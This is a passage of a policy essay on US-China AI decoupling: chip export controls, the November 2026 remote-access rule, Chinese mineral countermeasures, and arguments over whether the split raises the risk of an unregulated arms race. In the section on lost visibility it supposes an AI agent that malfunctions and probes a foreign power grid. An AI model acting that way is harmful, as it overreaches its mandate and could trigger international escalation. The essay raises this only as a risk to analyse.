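# Does separating the American and Chinese AI industries make an unregulated AI arms race more or less likely?

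## What decoupling means and how far it has gone

The United States and China have the world's two largest artificial intelligence (AI) industries, and for years both drew on the same supplies. Chinese companies trained their models on chips that the American company Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured. American laboratories hired graduates of Chinese universities, American funds bought stakes in Chinese start-ups, and researchers in each country built on papers from the other. Since October 2022 the two governments have been cutting these connections. Washington has mostly restricted computing hardware, and Beijing has mostly restricted the minerals that go into it. People disagree about whether this makes a reckless race more or less likely, partly because they use the same words to mean different things.

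### The terms

Decoupling means deliberately cutting links between two countries' technology industries. Each link can be cut to a different degree. For example, two countries can stop trading advanced chips but still read each other's research. Each country has its own AI ecosystem, meaning the chips, computing, models, researchers, money and standards that go into its AI.

Rivals are in an AI arms race when they speed up development in response to each other. The race is unregulated if neither domestic law nor an agreement between them sets binding limits. Two countries could race hard under strict laws, or have no AI laws and not race at all.

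The political scientist John Herz coined the phrase "security dilemma" in 1950 for a situation in which one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe and respond in kind, even if neither wants a fight. An American official may see keeping chips out of Chinese weapons programmes as defence, while a Chinese official sees an attempt to hold back the whole economy and looks for something to restrict in return.

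Guardrails are rules or practices that limit how people build, test, release or use AI, whether set by law, treaty or the developer's own policy. Arms control is a narrower term for agreements between rivals to limit weapons or their use, so that war is less likely or less damaging. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping such an agreement. President Trump said in November 2026 that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), so it is hard to tell whether he meant arms control or something looser.

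The word "race" also covers three different contests. Companies compete for customers and revenue, armed forces compete to put AI into weapons, intelligence and command, and developers compete to build the most capable general systems. A frontier model is one at or near the top of that last contest at a given date. A developer's or country's lead is how far it is ahead of the next, in months or benchmark points. Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up. All three contests use much the same hardware, so a single chip rule can affect all of them. But success in one does not guarantee success in another. A good targeting system may run on a small model and a cheap chip, and the company with the best general model may lose money on it.

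### The links that governments and companies can cut

- Chips and chipmaking tools. Governments restrict these through export controls, which are legal limits on selling or transferring listed goods, software or technology abroad. Only a few companies make the best processors and the machines that print them, so there are few sellers to watch.
- Remote access, which means renting the processing power ("compute") of chips that sit in someone else's data centre, often in a third country. No hardware crosses the customer's border.
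- Models. Anyone may download and run an open-weight model, because its developer has published the trained parameters. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and the developer can turn customers away: OpenAI blocked Chinese access to its programming interface in 2024, and Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership in 2025. A rival with some access to a closed model can still learn from it by distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one.
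- Researchers and publications. Visas, funding rules and research agreements all bear on this link. The two governments renewed their science and technology agreement in December 2024 but narrowed it to basic research.
- Investment. Since January 2025 a US Treasury rule has barred some American investments in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology and required investors to report others.
- Standards, the shared technical specifications that let products work together and give testers a common vocabulary.

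### American controls from 2022 to early 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, issued the first broad chip controls on China on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced computing chips, supercomputers and semiconductor manufacturing, according to the agency's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower connections between processors, which it could still sell to China.

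BIS closed that gap in October 2023. National Law Review (2023) lists three rules: one on chips, one on manufacturing equipment, and one that added companies to the Entity List, the register of foreign organisations that American suppliers need a licence to ship to. BIS kept the licence requirement for the whole of China but judged chips by their processing performance instead of their connection speed. In December 2024, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor, though *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, notes a licence exception that still let American companies supply less advanced factories.

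In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended export controls focused on China to the whole world. It would have sorted all countries into tiers with different licensing terms and put some model weights (the trained parameters) under export control for the first time. Exporters were to begin complying with most of the rule on 15 May, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments that the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

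The administration changed its policy on direct chip sales to China several times. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 export limits. Officials stopped its sale in April 2025 by requiring a licence, relented in July, and in August agreed to grant licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the H200, a chip with more than six times the H20's rated performance, this time for 25 per cent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then changed the review policy for certain chips bound for China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Under its conditions, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume that its maker ships to American customers, and the buyer must screen its own customers to keep unauthorised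 parties from using the chips remotely.

In November 2026, Trump wanted China to get only "older chips", though he told reporters he would accept selling none. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that he has also suggested China might get Blackwell chips, a more recent Nvidia generation, in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. This approach would keep Chinese buyers some distance behind the best hardware without cutting them off completely.

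Other measures are suspended. Under the trade truce that Trump and Xi struck in late 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended a rule that applied its controls to affiliates of listed companies. The suspension lasts one year, to 9 November 2026, unless extended.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could often rent one in Malaysia. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. In *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, Tang (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast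 Asia. Megaspeed is also suspected of diverting chips to China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule restricting remote access to American AI on 15 November 2026, and the rule took effect four days later. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to keep companies from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's official name for AI, following an executive order by Trump.) The same statement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The law firm WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it at all.

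On paper, the licence requirement covers supplying the chips, not renting out their computing power. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, needs a licence if they know the hardware will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch count of 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule applies wherever the data centre is. Under the interpretation in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese, and so does a customer of any nationality that trains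 models on a Chinese company's behalf.

The set amount is 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance". BIS rates a chip by multiplying the trillions of operations it can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation, then adds up the ratings of all the chips. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a rating of roughly 15,800 and puts the limit at about 750 chips. The H200 has more memory but the same rating. If a data centre in Johor rents 700 H100s to a Chinese developer, the total is 11.1 million units and no licence is needed. Another 100 chips would bring it to 12.6 million, and the control would apply. Splitting the order between two sites does not avoid the control if the operator runs them as one pool, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together.

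That is a low limit. WilmerHale notes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence, as a low-volume order. Developers could still do serious work within the limit. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, said it trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 H800 chips over about 2.8 million chip-hours. The same run would take about five months on 750 of those chips, instead of two. But V3 is two years old, and a frontier model now takes far more compute.

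Several provisions are aimed at exporters who avoid finding out how their chips will be used. An exporter must obtain information about how the data centre checks its own customers, and if the data centre cannot or will not supply enough of it, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. The control also applies after delivery. An operator that already has covered chips must get permission before renting them to Chinese customers above the limit, even though no hardware moves (National Law Review, 2026).

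BIS exempted one kind of work, "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content to users, provided that the supplier reports the arrangement. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. ByteDance could presumably keep renting chips to choose which video a user sees next, but it would need a licence to rent chips above the limit to train a chatbot. The exemption is about as clear an attempt as American officials have made to leave part of the commercial race alone while restricting the race to build general systems.

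A second control depends on the chips' destination. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence regardless of use, because BIS sees a higher risk that chips sent there will be passed on. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports, but this exemption does not cover the data-centre control. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries to which shipments need licences, up from about 40. Lawyers disagree about the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight lists a new licence requirement for it, whereas Legal 500 describes the favourable treatment of July 2026 as continuing, with a presumption of approval. Both say that shipments to recipients BIS has approved in advance need no licence.

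Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, which works out to a deadline of 17 February 2027. After that they "face future export restrictions". It seems unclear what this involves. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not say which prohibition the licence would lift, and Legal 500 lists as an open question what happens to an operator that has applied but still has no licence when the 90 days end. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so details may change.

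BIS may also not have had the power to do this. It had earlier backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new authority from Congress. The bill has passed the House of Representatives but has not become law, so an affected company could argue in court that BIS lacked the authority.

The same rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. It also requires contract manufacturers to get a licence before shipping certain advanced chips for designers that BIS has neither approved nor authorised. BOL News reports in *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* that South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers have suspended some shipments to Chinese customers because of the new restrictions. BOL News is a small outlet, and the claim needs confirming.

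### China's measures

The Chinese government responded within two days. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, in a statement carried by Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

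China has the means to restrict mineral supplies. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite, according to US Geological Survey estimates for 2025 cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Makers of chips, satellites and weapons need gallium and germanium.

In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, China banned exports of dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military applications, to American military users. The same notice generally banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and added stricter checks on graphite. In April 2025, during a fight over tariffs, Beijing put seven rare earth elements under export control. It broadened the rare earth restrictions in October, borrowing an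 American technique. Washington has long claimed authority over foreign goods that contain American technology or derive from it, and Beijing now claimed authority over some foreign goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value.

Most of this is now on hold. Trump and Xi met in Busan in late October 2025, and the following month China suspended the general ban and the October additions for a year. It has since extended both suspensions, to 10 January 2027 for the rare earth measures and 27 January 2027 for the general ban. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), reads the latest extension as a pause in measures aimed at the United States, not an end to the control regime, since general licensing requirements remain. Global Times' *China extends suspension of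 dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the ban on supplying American military users also stays. The December 2024 notice was widely seen as a response to chip controls, but the April 2025 measures answered tariffs, and Beijing would probably want this leverage in a trade war even without chip controls.

China has also been reducing its chip ties with the United States, so American permission to sell chips does not guarantee that Chinese companies will buy them. In 2024 the state started a third semiconductor investment fund with 344 billion yuan, about 47 billion dollars. When Washington allowed Nvidia to resume sales of its H20 chip in July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned the company over alleged security risks in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. In November 2025, Reuters reported that officials had told state-funded data centres to use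 only Chinese AI chips.

There is less evidence of decoupling in AI models. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required providers to file many public generative AI services with regulators, and the main American chatbots are not available in mainland China. Beijing has also reportedly given instructions against using American models and moved towards keeping the most capable Chinese models closed. The evidence for these two steps is weaker than for the mineral controls, which China published as notices. If the report about closed models is accurate, it would be a large change, because many foreign users first came to Chinese models through open releases.

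### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Each government has also been gathering partners. The United States announced Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind chips and AI, from minerals upwards. On 15 November 2026 ten of its participants signed a non-binding political declaration in San Francisco that calls protecting these supply chains a "shared endeavour". The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* lists them as the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), sets up working groups and reaffirms cooperation on enforcing each participant's own policies.

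China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to an editorial in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, WAICO had 29 founding members and 37 members by November, mostly developing countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam. The editorial counts 26 signatories to Pax Silica. It compares the two groups to NATO and the Warsaw Pact but sensibly withdraws much of the comparison, because Pax Silica has no obligation like NATO's mutual defence and several governments deal with both sides. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups. Within days of signing the San Francisco declaration, Australia agreed to an AI dialogue with Beijing, and Singapore's prime minister discussed working with China on AI in healthcare and manufacturing.

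Membership also does not determine how Washington treats a country. Of the five countries that BIS singled out for chip licences, Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia are in WAICO, but Singapore signed the American declaration on the day BIS announced the rule. BIS appears to have based its choice more on where chips leak than on which agreements countries have signed.

### What is still connected

Minerals still move under the truce, at least until January 2027. Pax Silica has no quick substitute for them because China is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 per cent, according to International Energy Agency data cited by The Standard. American companies may still apply to sell older chips to China, and Chinese companies may still rent up to about 750 H100s' worth of compute from a foreign data centre without triggering the new control. Engineers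 from both countries sit on the same international committee for AI standards, and most published research remains open to anyone.

The clearest connection from China to the United States is the open-weight model. Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, said in October 2025 that his company's customer-service agent relied heavily on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and that Qwen was good, fast and cheap. An American company can download such a model, run it on its own servers and adapt it. It needs no Chinese chips or continuing permission from the developer, and a later export ban could not take the copy back, but the company still depends on the developer for new versions.

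## The case that decoupling makes an unregulated race more likely

Airbnb runs its customer service partly on a Chinese AI model, so it has something to lose if relations with China collapse. Critics of decoupling think that ties like this help keep the two countries from racing without limits. They describe five mechanisms, each of which could work without the others. Cutting links may leave each country with less to lose from a rupture and less able to see what the other is doing. Companies that no longer sell in each other's markets may stop answering to the same customers and regulators. A government that cannot buy a technology may make self-sufficiency a national goal. A country that thinks it is falling behind for good may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

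Arguments against AI rivalry in general may give reason to fear a race without rules, but they don't show whether decoupling makes one more likely. For example, Nur Laiq's *Want AI Regulation?* compares the contest to a nuclear build-up in which private laboratories competed to make bombs with no rules to stop them. Laiq, a fellow at New York University's Center on International Cooperation, wants Washington and Beijing to sign a deal on AI first, but they could do that while cutting their trade in chips, or keep trading freely without a deal.

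### Less to lose

Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who worked in China for nearly two decades, argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) that as the two ecosystems split, China will depend less on the United States and Washington will have less leverage in future negotiations. Suppose Washington wanted Chinese developers to check, before release, whether their models could help someone make a bioweapon. It could offer more Nvidia chips to developers that complied, or threaten to withhold chips from those that refused. Neither the offer nor the threat would have much effect on a developer that trains on Huawei chips.

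The American and Chinese AI industries depend on each other. Xinger Wei and Peiyu Zhan, innovation researchers at the University of Manchester, measured this dependence by field in 2025. They found that China still relied heavily on American technology for foundational techniques such as advanced algorithms, while the United States relied on Chinese manufacturing and supply chains in robotics.

The same reasoning applies to war over Taiwan. A Chinese company that buys chips made by TSMC would lose its supplier if fighting closed the factories. If export controls have already cut the company off, a war would do it less harm.

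Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, set out the theory behind this mechanism in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). Liberals had long argued that trade makes war too costly, while realists argued that dependence makes states feel vulnerable. Copeland thinks either can be right, because leaders who expect trade to continue have a reason to keep the peace, but those who expect a cutoff may decide to go to war while they still can. One of his cases is Japan, which bought about 80 per cent of its oil from the United States. Washington effectively ended the shipments by freezing Japanese assets in July 1941, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December.

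In simplified form, the value a state expects from trade is

E = pB − (1 − p)C

where p is the probability that trade continues, B is the benefit if it does, and C is the cost of losing it after the economy has come to rely on it. Take an invented case in which imported chips are worth 10 to a country and losing them would cost it 20. If its leaders think supply is 90 per cent likely to continue, E is 9 − 2 = 7. At 50 per cent, E is 5 − 10 = −5, and the country would be better off without the dependence. The break-even probability is C/(B + C), which is two-thirds here. If losing the chips would cost 40, it rises to 80 per cent. In other words, the more a country relies on imports, the more confident its leaders need to be that the imports will last.

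After Washington's reversals over the H20, it would be hard for a Chinese buyer to be that confident about American chips.

Still, trade-expectations theory only partly supports the critics. It implies that a country is most dangerous when it depends on a rival and expects to lose access. China has been roughly in that position over advanced chips since October 2022, and the United States over rare earths since April 2025. A complete split would leave neither country any trade to protect, but it would also end the fear of a cutoff. Copeland was also explaining wars and hard-line security policies, so applying his theory to AI requires assuming that leaders who expect a cutoff would develop AI faster, not just stockpile chips.

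### Less to see

Until October 2022, engineers from American toolmakers worked inside Chinese chip plants and could see what the plants were able to make. New controls then restricted what Americans could do for advanced Chinese factories, and the companies pulled their people out. Paul Triolo writes in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* (2026) that this drastically reduced what American companies know about Chinese chipmaking. Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, is probably the most persistent critic of the chip controls.

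Worse information makes planners more cautious. If American analysts can say only that Chinese chipmakers are between one and five years behind, a planner responsible for national security will prepare for a gap of one year. Chinese planners do the same with their own guesses. Each side then speeds up to match a rival that may be less advanced than it assumes. This applies to military AI as well as to general systems, and AI capabilities are especially hard to estimate. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong.

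Triolo thinks that what each government believes about the other may matter more than which is actually ahead. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), he describes a future in which the leading developers keep their models closed and work closely with their own governments, while the two governments don't talk to each other. He calls the resulting potential for misunderstanding and escalation the primary risk around AI development. He also argues that American policy on controls has blocked an international safety regime and will keep blocking one, since no guardrails can be globally acceptable without Chinese participation. Several leading Chinese AI organisations are on American blacklists, which makes it harder for them to attend international conferences.

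The damage to conferences is plausible, but the claim that controls rule out agreement looks too strong. Trump announced "joint guardrails" in the same month as the remote-access rule, although nobody knows yet what the guardrails contain.

Losing sight of each other's AI work also makes accidents more dangerous. In *Beyond the AI Race*, written at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao Qian worries that one country could mistake an AI malfunction in the other for a deliberate attack. If an American company's AI agent malfunctioned and started probing a Chinese power grid, Chinese engineers who knew the developer's staff could ask them what had happened. Without such contacts, they might have to judge quickly from the intrusion alone. Most of the paper attacks the language of the "race". On decoupling, it claims only that a split technological landscape would slow innovation, make global risks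 harder to manage and raise the risk of miscalculation.

Information about safety could also help. A developer has less reason to skip its own tests if it knows that its rival tests models for months before release. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers greater awareness of each other's safety practices one of two main purposes of talks between the countries, though it expects decisions within each country to matter more than joint action.

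How much this matters depends partly on which game the two governments are playing. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so knowing more about the other doesn't change the best choice. Graylin thinks Washington wrongly assumes it is in a prisoner's dilemma, and that the commercial contest is closer to a stag hunt. Two hunters who work together can catch a stag that feeds both for four weeks. Either can catch a hare alone and eat for one week, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. The stag is therefore the better bet for a hunter who thinks the other is more than 25 per cent likely to help.

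Restraint in AI could work in the same way. Each government might hold back if it thought the other was likely enough to do so, and shared researchers, products and papers would help it judge. Graylin models the national-security side as a repeated prisoner's dilemma and recommends tit-for-tat, which means starting by cooperating and then copying the other side's last move. This strategy requires each government to see what the other has done.

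The evidence that research links between the two countries are weakening is better than the evidence that those links gave governments a clear view of each other's AI work. Wei and Zhan report fewer joint research projects, fewer patent-sharing agreements and fewer Chinese papers that cite American research. But they warn of duplicated research and slower innovation, not of an arms race. According to Graylin, before January 2025 neither government had much idea of what DeepSeek had achieved, although the company published its methods. In some theoretical models, more information about a rival can make a race worse. Losing sight of the other country's work seems most worrying in accidents and crises, when a government has to interpret events quickly.

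### Fewer shared customers and regulators

Companies that sell to the same customers have some reason to meet the same standards. Mark MacCarthy, a technology-policy scholar, thinks this common market is under threat because each country is moving towards barring the other's models (*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, 2026). Two House committees are investigating the risks of Chinese models, the Defense Department already bans them from its systems, and the State Department has told embassies to publicise their dangers. Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, which many researchers had been using through overseas proxies.

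MacCarthy expects bans to be costly, since Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. He also thinks access cannot continue without security guarantees. He proposes testing every model before release for the dangers of cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of human control. A neutral technical body would set the standards, and authorised auditors would issue certificates. The United States could enforce this for Chinese open-weight models through distributors. For example, Alibaba would need a certificate before Hugging Face, a site from which developers download models, could host a new version of Qwen.

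Under such a system, Alibaba would have a commercial reason to care about American safety tests. If Washington banned Qwen instead, Alibaba would have no American users to keep and no reason to pay an auditor. MacCarthy himself mostly argues that bans would hurt customers and protect American companies from competition. A scenario in Triolo's essay in The Cairo Review fits better with the further claim that companies in sealed markets answer mainly to a state that wants to win. He imagines officials in both countries deciding that the race to general AI has come down to one or two companies, and steering scarce computing power to them. Those companies would first have to please the officials who allotted their chips.

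Two things weaken this mechanism. First, a sealed market can still have strict rules. Chinese regulators have checked more than 700 models before release, according to Graylin in the Council on Foreign Relations' interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* (2026), available as an automated transcript. Second, American and Chinese companies would still compete in other markets. If both want to sell in Brazil or the European Union, regulators there can hold them to the same rules.

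That would change if other countries had to choose a side. A commentary from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) warns that full decoupling could produce rival blocs with incompatible standards, and that AI could become subordinate to "strategic hostility" as the split deepens. In *Divergence without divorce*, Chen and Chen (2025) similarly predict separate sets of AI technology with fewer connections between them, which would harm innovation and safety. They expect the split to be uneven rather than clean, and they don't say it would cause an arms race. They blame Washington, which is unsurprising because Chen Dingding and Chen Yingfan work at a Chinese think tank and their article appeared in the state newspaper China Daily.

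I expect incompatible standards to matter less for AI models than for telephone networks or operating systems because, as Wei and Zhan point out, language models sit on top of other software and do not need universal compatibility. A company can switch from one chatbot to another without rebuilding its network. Losing shared safety tests matters more, because a certificate is only useful abroad if foreign regulators accept the test behind it.

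### Self-sufficiency as a national goal

Graylin was in China when the United States imposed sanctions on Huawei and restricted sales of chipmaking machines. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, he recalls that the government called all his friends in the chip industry the next day to offer money and help finding customers. New rules then made data centres buy some of their chips from Chinese makers, whose products were three to five years behind and had attracted few buyers. The chipmakers could spend this new revenue on developing better chips.

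This is one man's recollection of conversations with friends, but Triolo describes the same process across the industry, with Chinese companies replacing American suppliers, finding ways round the controls and receiving coordinated state investment. Some Chinese toolmakers now compete with American ones in other countries. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) concludes that Chinese policymakers have good reason to go further towards a fully self-reliant chip supply chain.

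Denying individual companies technology can also push them to innovate. Graylin argues that DeepSeek developed cheaper training methods because it could buy only weakened American chips, and that it could hire top Chinese graduates because American visa policy kept many of them in China. He adds that Beijing helped unintentionally, because its crackdown on computerised share trading left DeepSeek's parent company, a hedge fund, with a large cluster of processors and little use for them.

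Strict export controls shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market and let Chinese chips take their place, as Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) warns. The commentary also claims that AI progress has levelled off, which now looks wrong, but its point about suppliers does not depend on that claim.

China was trying to build up its own chip industry well before the American controls of October 2022. It set up its first national chip fund in 2014 and launched the Made in China 2025 industrial plan a year later. The controls seem to have made that goal more urgent and to have given Chinese chipmakers customers they had struggled to win.

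China can also build up its chip industry without racing to build the most capable AI. Graylin takes its reluctance to buy Nvidia's H200 as proof that it is not racing as America is. He estimates that the H200 is about twice as good as Huawei's chips, so a government in a hurry would have bought it, but Beijing preferred to protect the market for its own chipmakers. Graylin's reading may be too simple, because Triolo attributes the lack of sales up to late February 2026 to the conditions Washington had attached. But if he is right, mobilisation has so far slowed Chinese AI a little in exchange for independence. The danger would come later, if China gained its own supply of good chips. It could then race if it chose to, and Washington would have lost one way of restraining it.

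### The fear of falling behind

A country that expects to be much weaker in five years may prefer a confrontation now. Copeland made this argument in an earlier book, *The Origins of Major War* (2000), which attributes major wars to the fears of powerful states in decline. Rendall and colleagues apply the argument to AI. If one country seemed close to a system that would give it a decisive advantage, its rival might try to stop it by force, perhaps by attacking its data centres.

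They have doubts about how likely this is. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligent AI as science fiction, an attack may not destroy the programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But they note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

The side that is behind could also take more risks with its own AI. A laboratory that needs six months to test a model may release it after two if it expects the contest to be over before testing ends. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to lag behind a rival. This is the most direct way that falling behind could lead to an unregulated race, and it doesn't require a war. But the risk-taking comes from the belief that the winner takes everything, which two countries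 with open trade could also hold.

Triolo connects the fear to chip controls through Taiwan. American developers train their best models on chips that TSMC makes there, while Washington keeps the same chips from their Chinese competitors. He argues that if Beijing came to believe American companies were nearing general AI, it might take action against Taiwan that it would not otherwise consider. If China had equal access to the factories, it would have less to gain from shutting them.

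Rendall and colleagues fear that China, which does not appear to be racing yet, may feel compelled to race if the narrative of an AI race takes hold. They do not claim that decoupling makes an unregulated race more likely, but they cite the relaxation of American chip controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently raced either. That implies that tighter controls could look like racing.

This mechanism is in tension with the previous one. If controls mainly help China build its own industry, Beijing has less reason to fear permanent inferiority. If they hold China back, the fear makes sense, but self-sufficiency is a long way off. Critics who say that controls both fail to hold China back and frighten Beijing need to explain when each applies. One answer is that controls could hold China back for several years while its own chipmakers catch up, and Beijing would be most afraid during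 those years. Another is that leaders act on what they expect, and may fear falling behind even if it never happens.

### When dependence is the threat

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman showed in "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019) how states can turn links into weapons, whereas the critics so far have mostly treated links as a restraint. Global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and a government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

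AI has several such hubs. Washington can restrict Nvidia's chips and access to American models, and Beijing can restrict the minerals that go into chips and missiles. Graylin and Rosenwasser recount that on 12 June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, citing a possible way around their cyber safeguards. A foreign company that had built its business on those models would have learned that depending on them was risky. MacCarthy calls the power to cut off access an effective kill switch and thinks it will make other countries reluctant to give up Chinese models.

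This objection most weakens the argument about stakes. Dependence restrains a country only if its leaders expect supply to continue, and after four years of controls and countermeasures neither Washington nor Beijing has much reason to expect that. Even a country that remains dependent may not give way. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* cites three conditions for sanctions and tariffs to work, drawn from William Norris, an expert on economic statecraft at Texas A&M University. The target must need the trade more than the country applying the pressure does, it must be unable to buy the same thing elsewhere at a similar price, and the concession demanded must be small enough to accept. No amount of economic pain will make a state give up an interest it considers existential. So chip sales might secure an agreement to share safety tests, but they are unlikely to stop a government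 from building a system it thinks its survival depends on.

The argument that decoupling makes it harder for each country to see what the other is doing holds up better, but only for some links. When Chinese authorities told users to remove Anthropic's models, they cited security flaws that would allow American surveillance. A commercial product can therefore add to suspicion if it lets one government see into the other's economy. Published papers, conferences and direct contact between safety researchers carry less of this risk, because both sides can learn from them and neither controls the channel.

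Shared markets can still restrain companies if neither government can close them at will. MacCarthy's neutral standards body would help prevent such closures, but its certificates would be of little use to companies if either government could override them at short notice.

The argument that export controls push China to build its own industry still holds, but ending the controls would not remove that push. Once Chinese leaders have seen a supplier cut their companies off, they have reason to build their own industry even if the supplier resumes sales. American leaders have the same reason to develop their own supply of rare earths. Renewed American sales might slow China's progress toward self-sufficiency by taking customers from Chinese producers, which could be why Beijing has been wary of those sales.

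The fear of a closing window is the hardest to remedy with trade, because it depends on relative power. Selling China better chips would shrink the American lead, which would reduce China's fear of falling behind but give Washington more reason to fear being overtaken.

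## The case that decoupling makes an unregulated race less likely

Supporters of export controls think the American lead makes restraint possible. A developer that is a year ahead of its rival can spend three months testing a model and stay in first place, while one that is only a month ahead cannot. Supporters also expect controls to reduce the number of developers that would have to agree to a limit, to keep chips from the Chinese armed forces, and to give Washington something to bargain with. One policy may not achieve all of this, because a government that refuses to sell chips on any terms cannot also offer them in return for an agreement.

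The idea of combining a lead with restraint predates the current alarm about AI. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, wanted the United States to stay several generations ahead of China in chips and AI. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), he recalls assuming that China was determined to overtake the United States and that the two countries would have to live alongside each other whatever happened. He therefore wanted to compete hard while leaving room for cooperation. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, goes further and argues that democracies can slow down only because they are ahead.

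### A lead to spend on caution

Amodei wanted to keep China behind well before he wanted to slow AI development. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the AI supply chain, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would gain military superiority and offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support.

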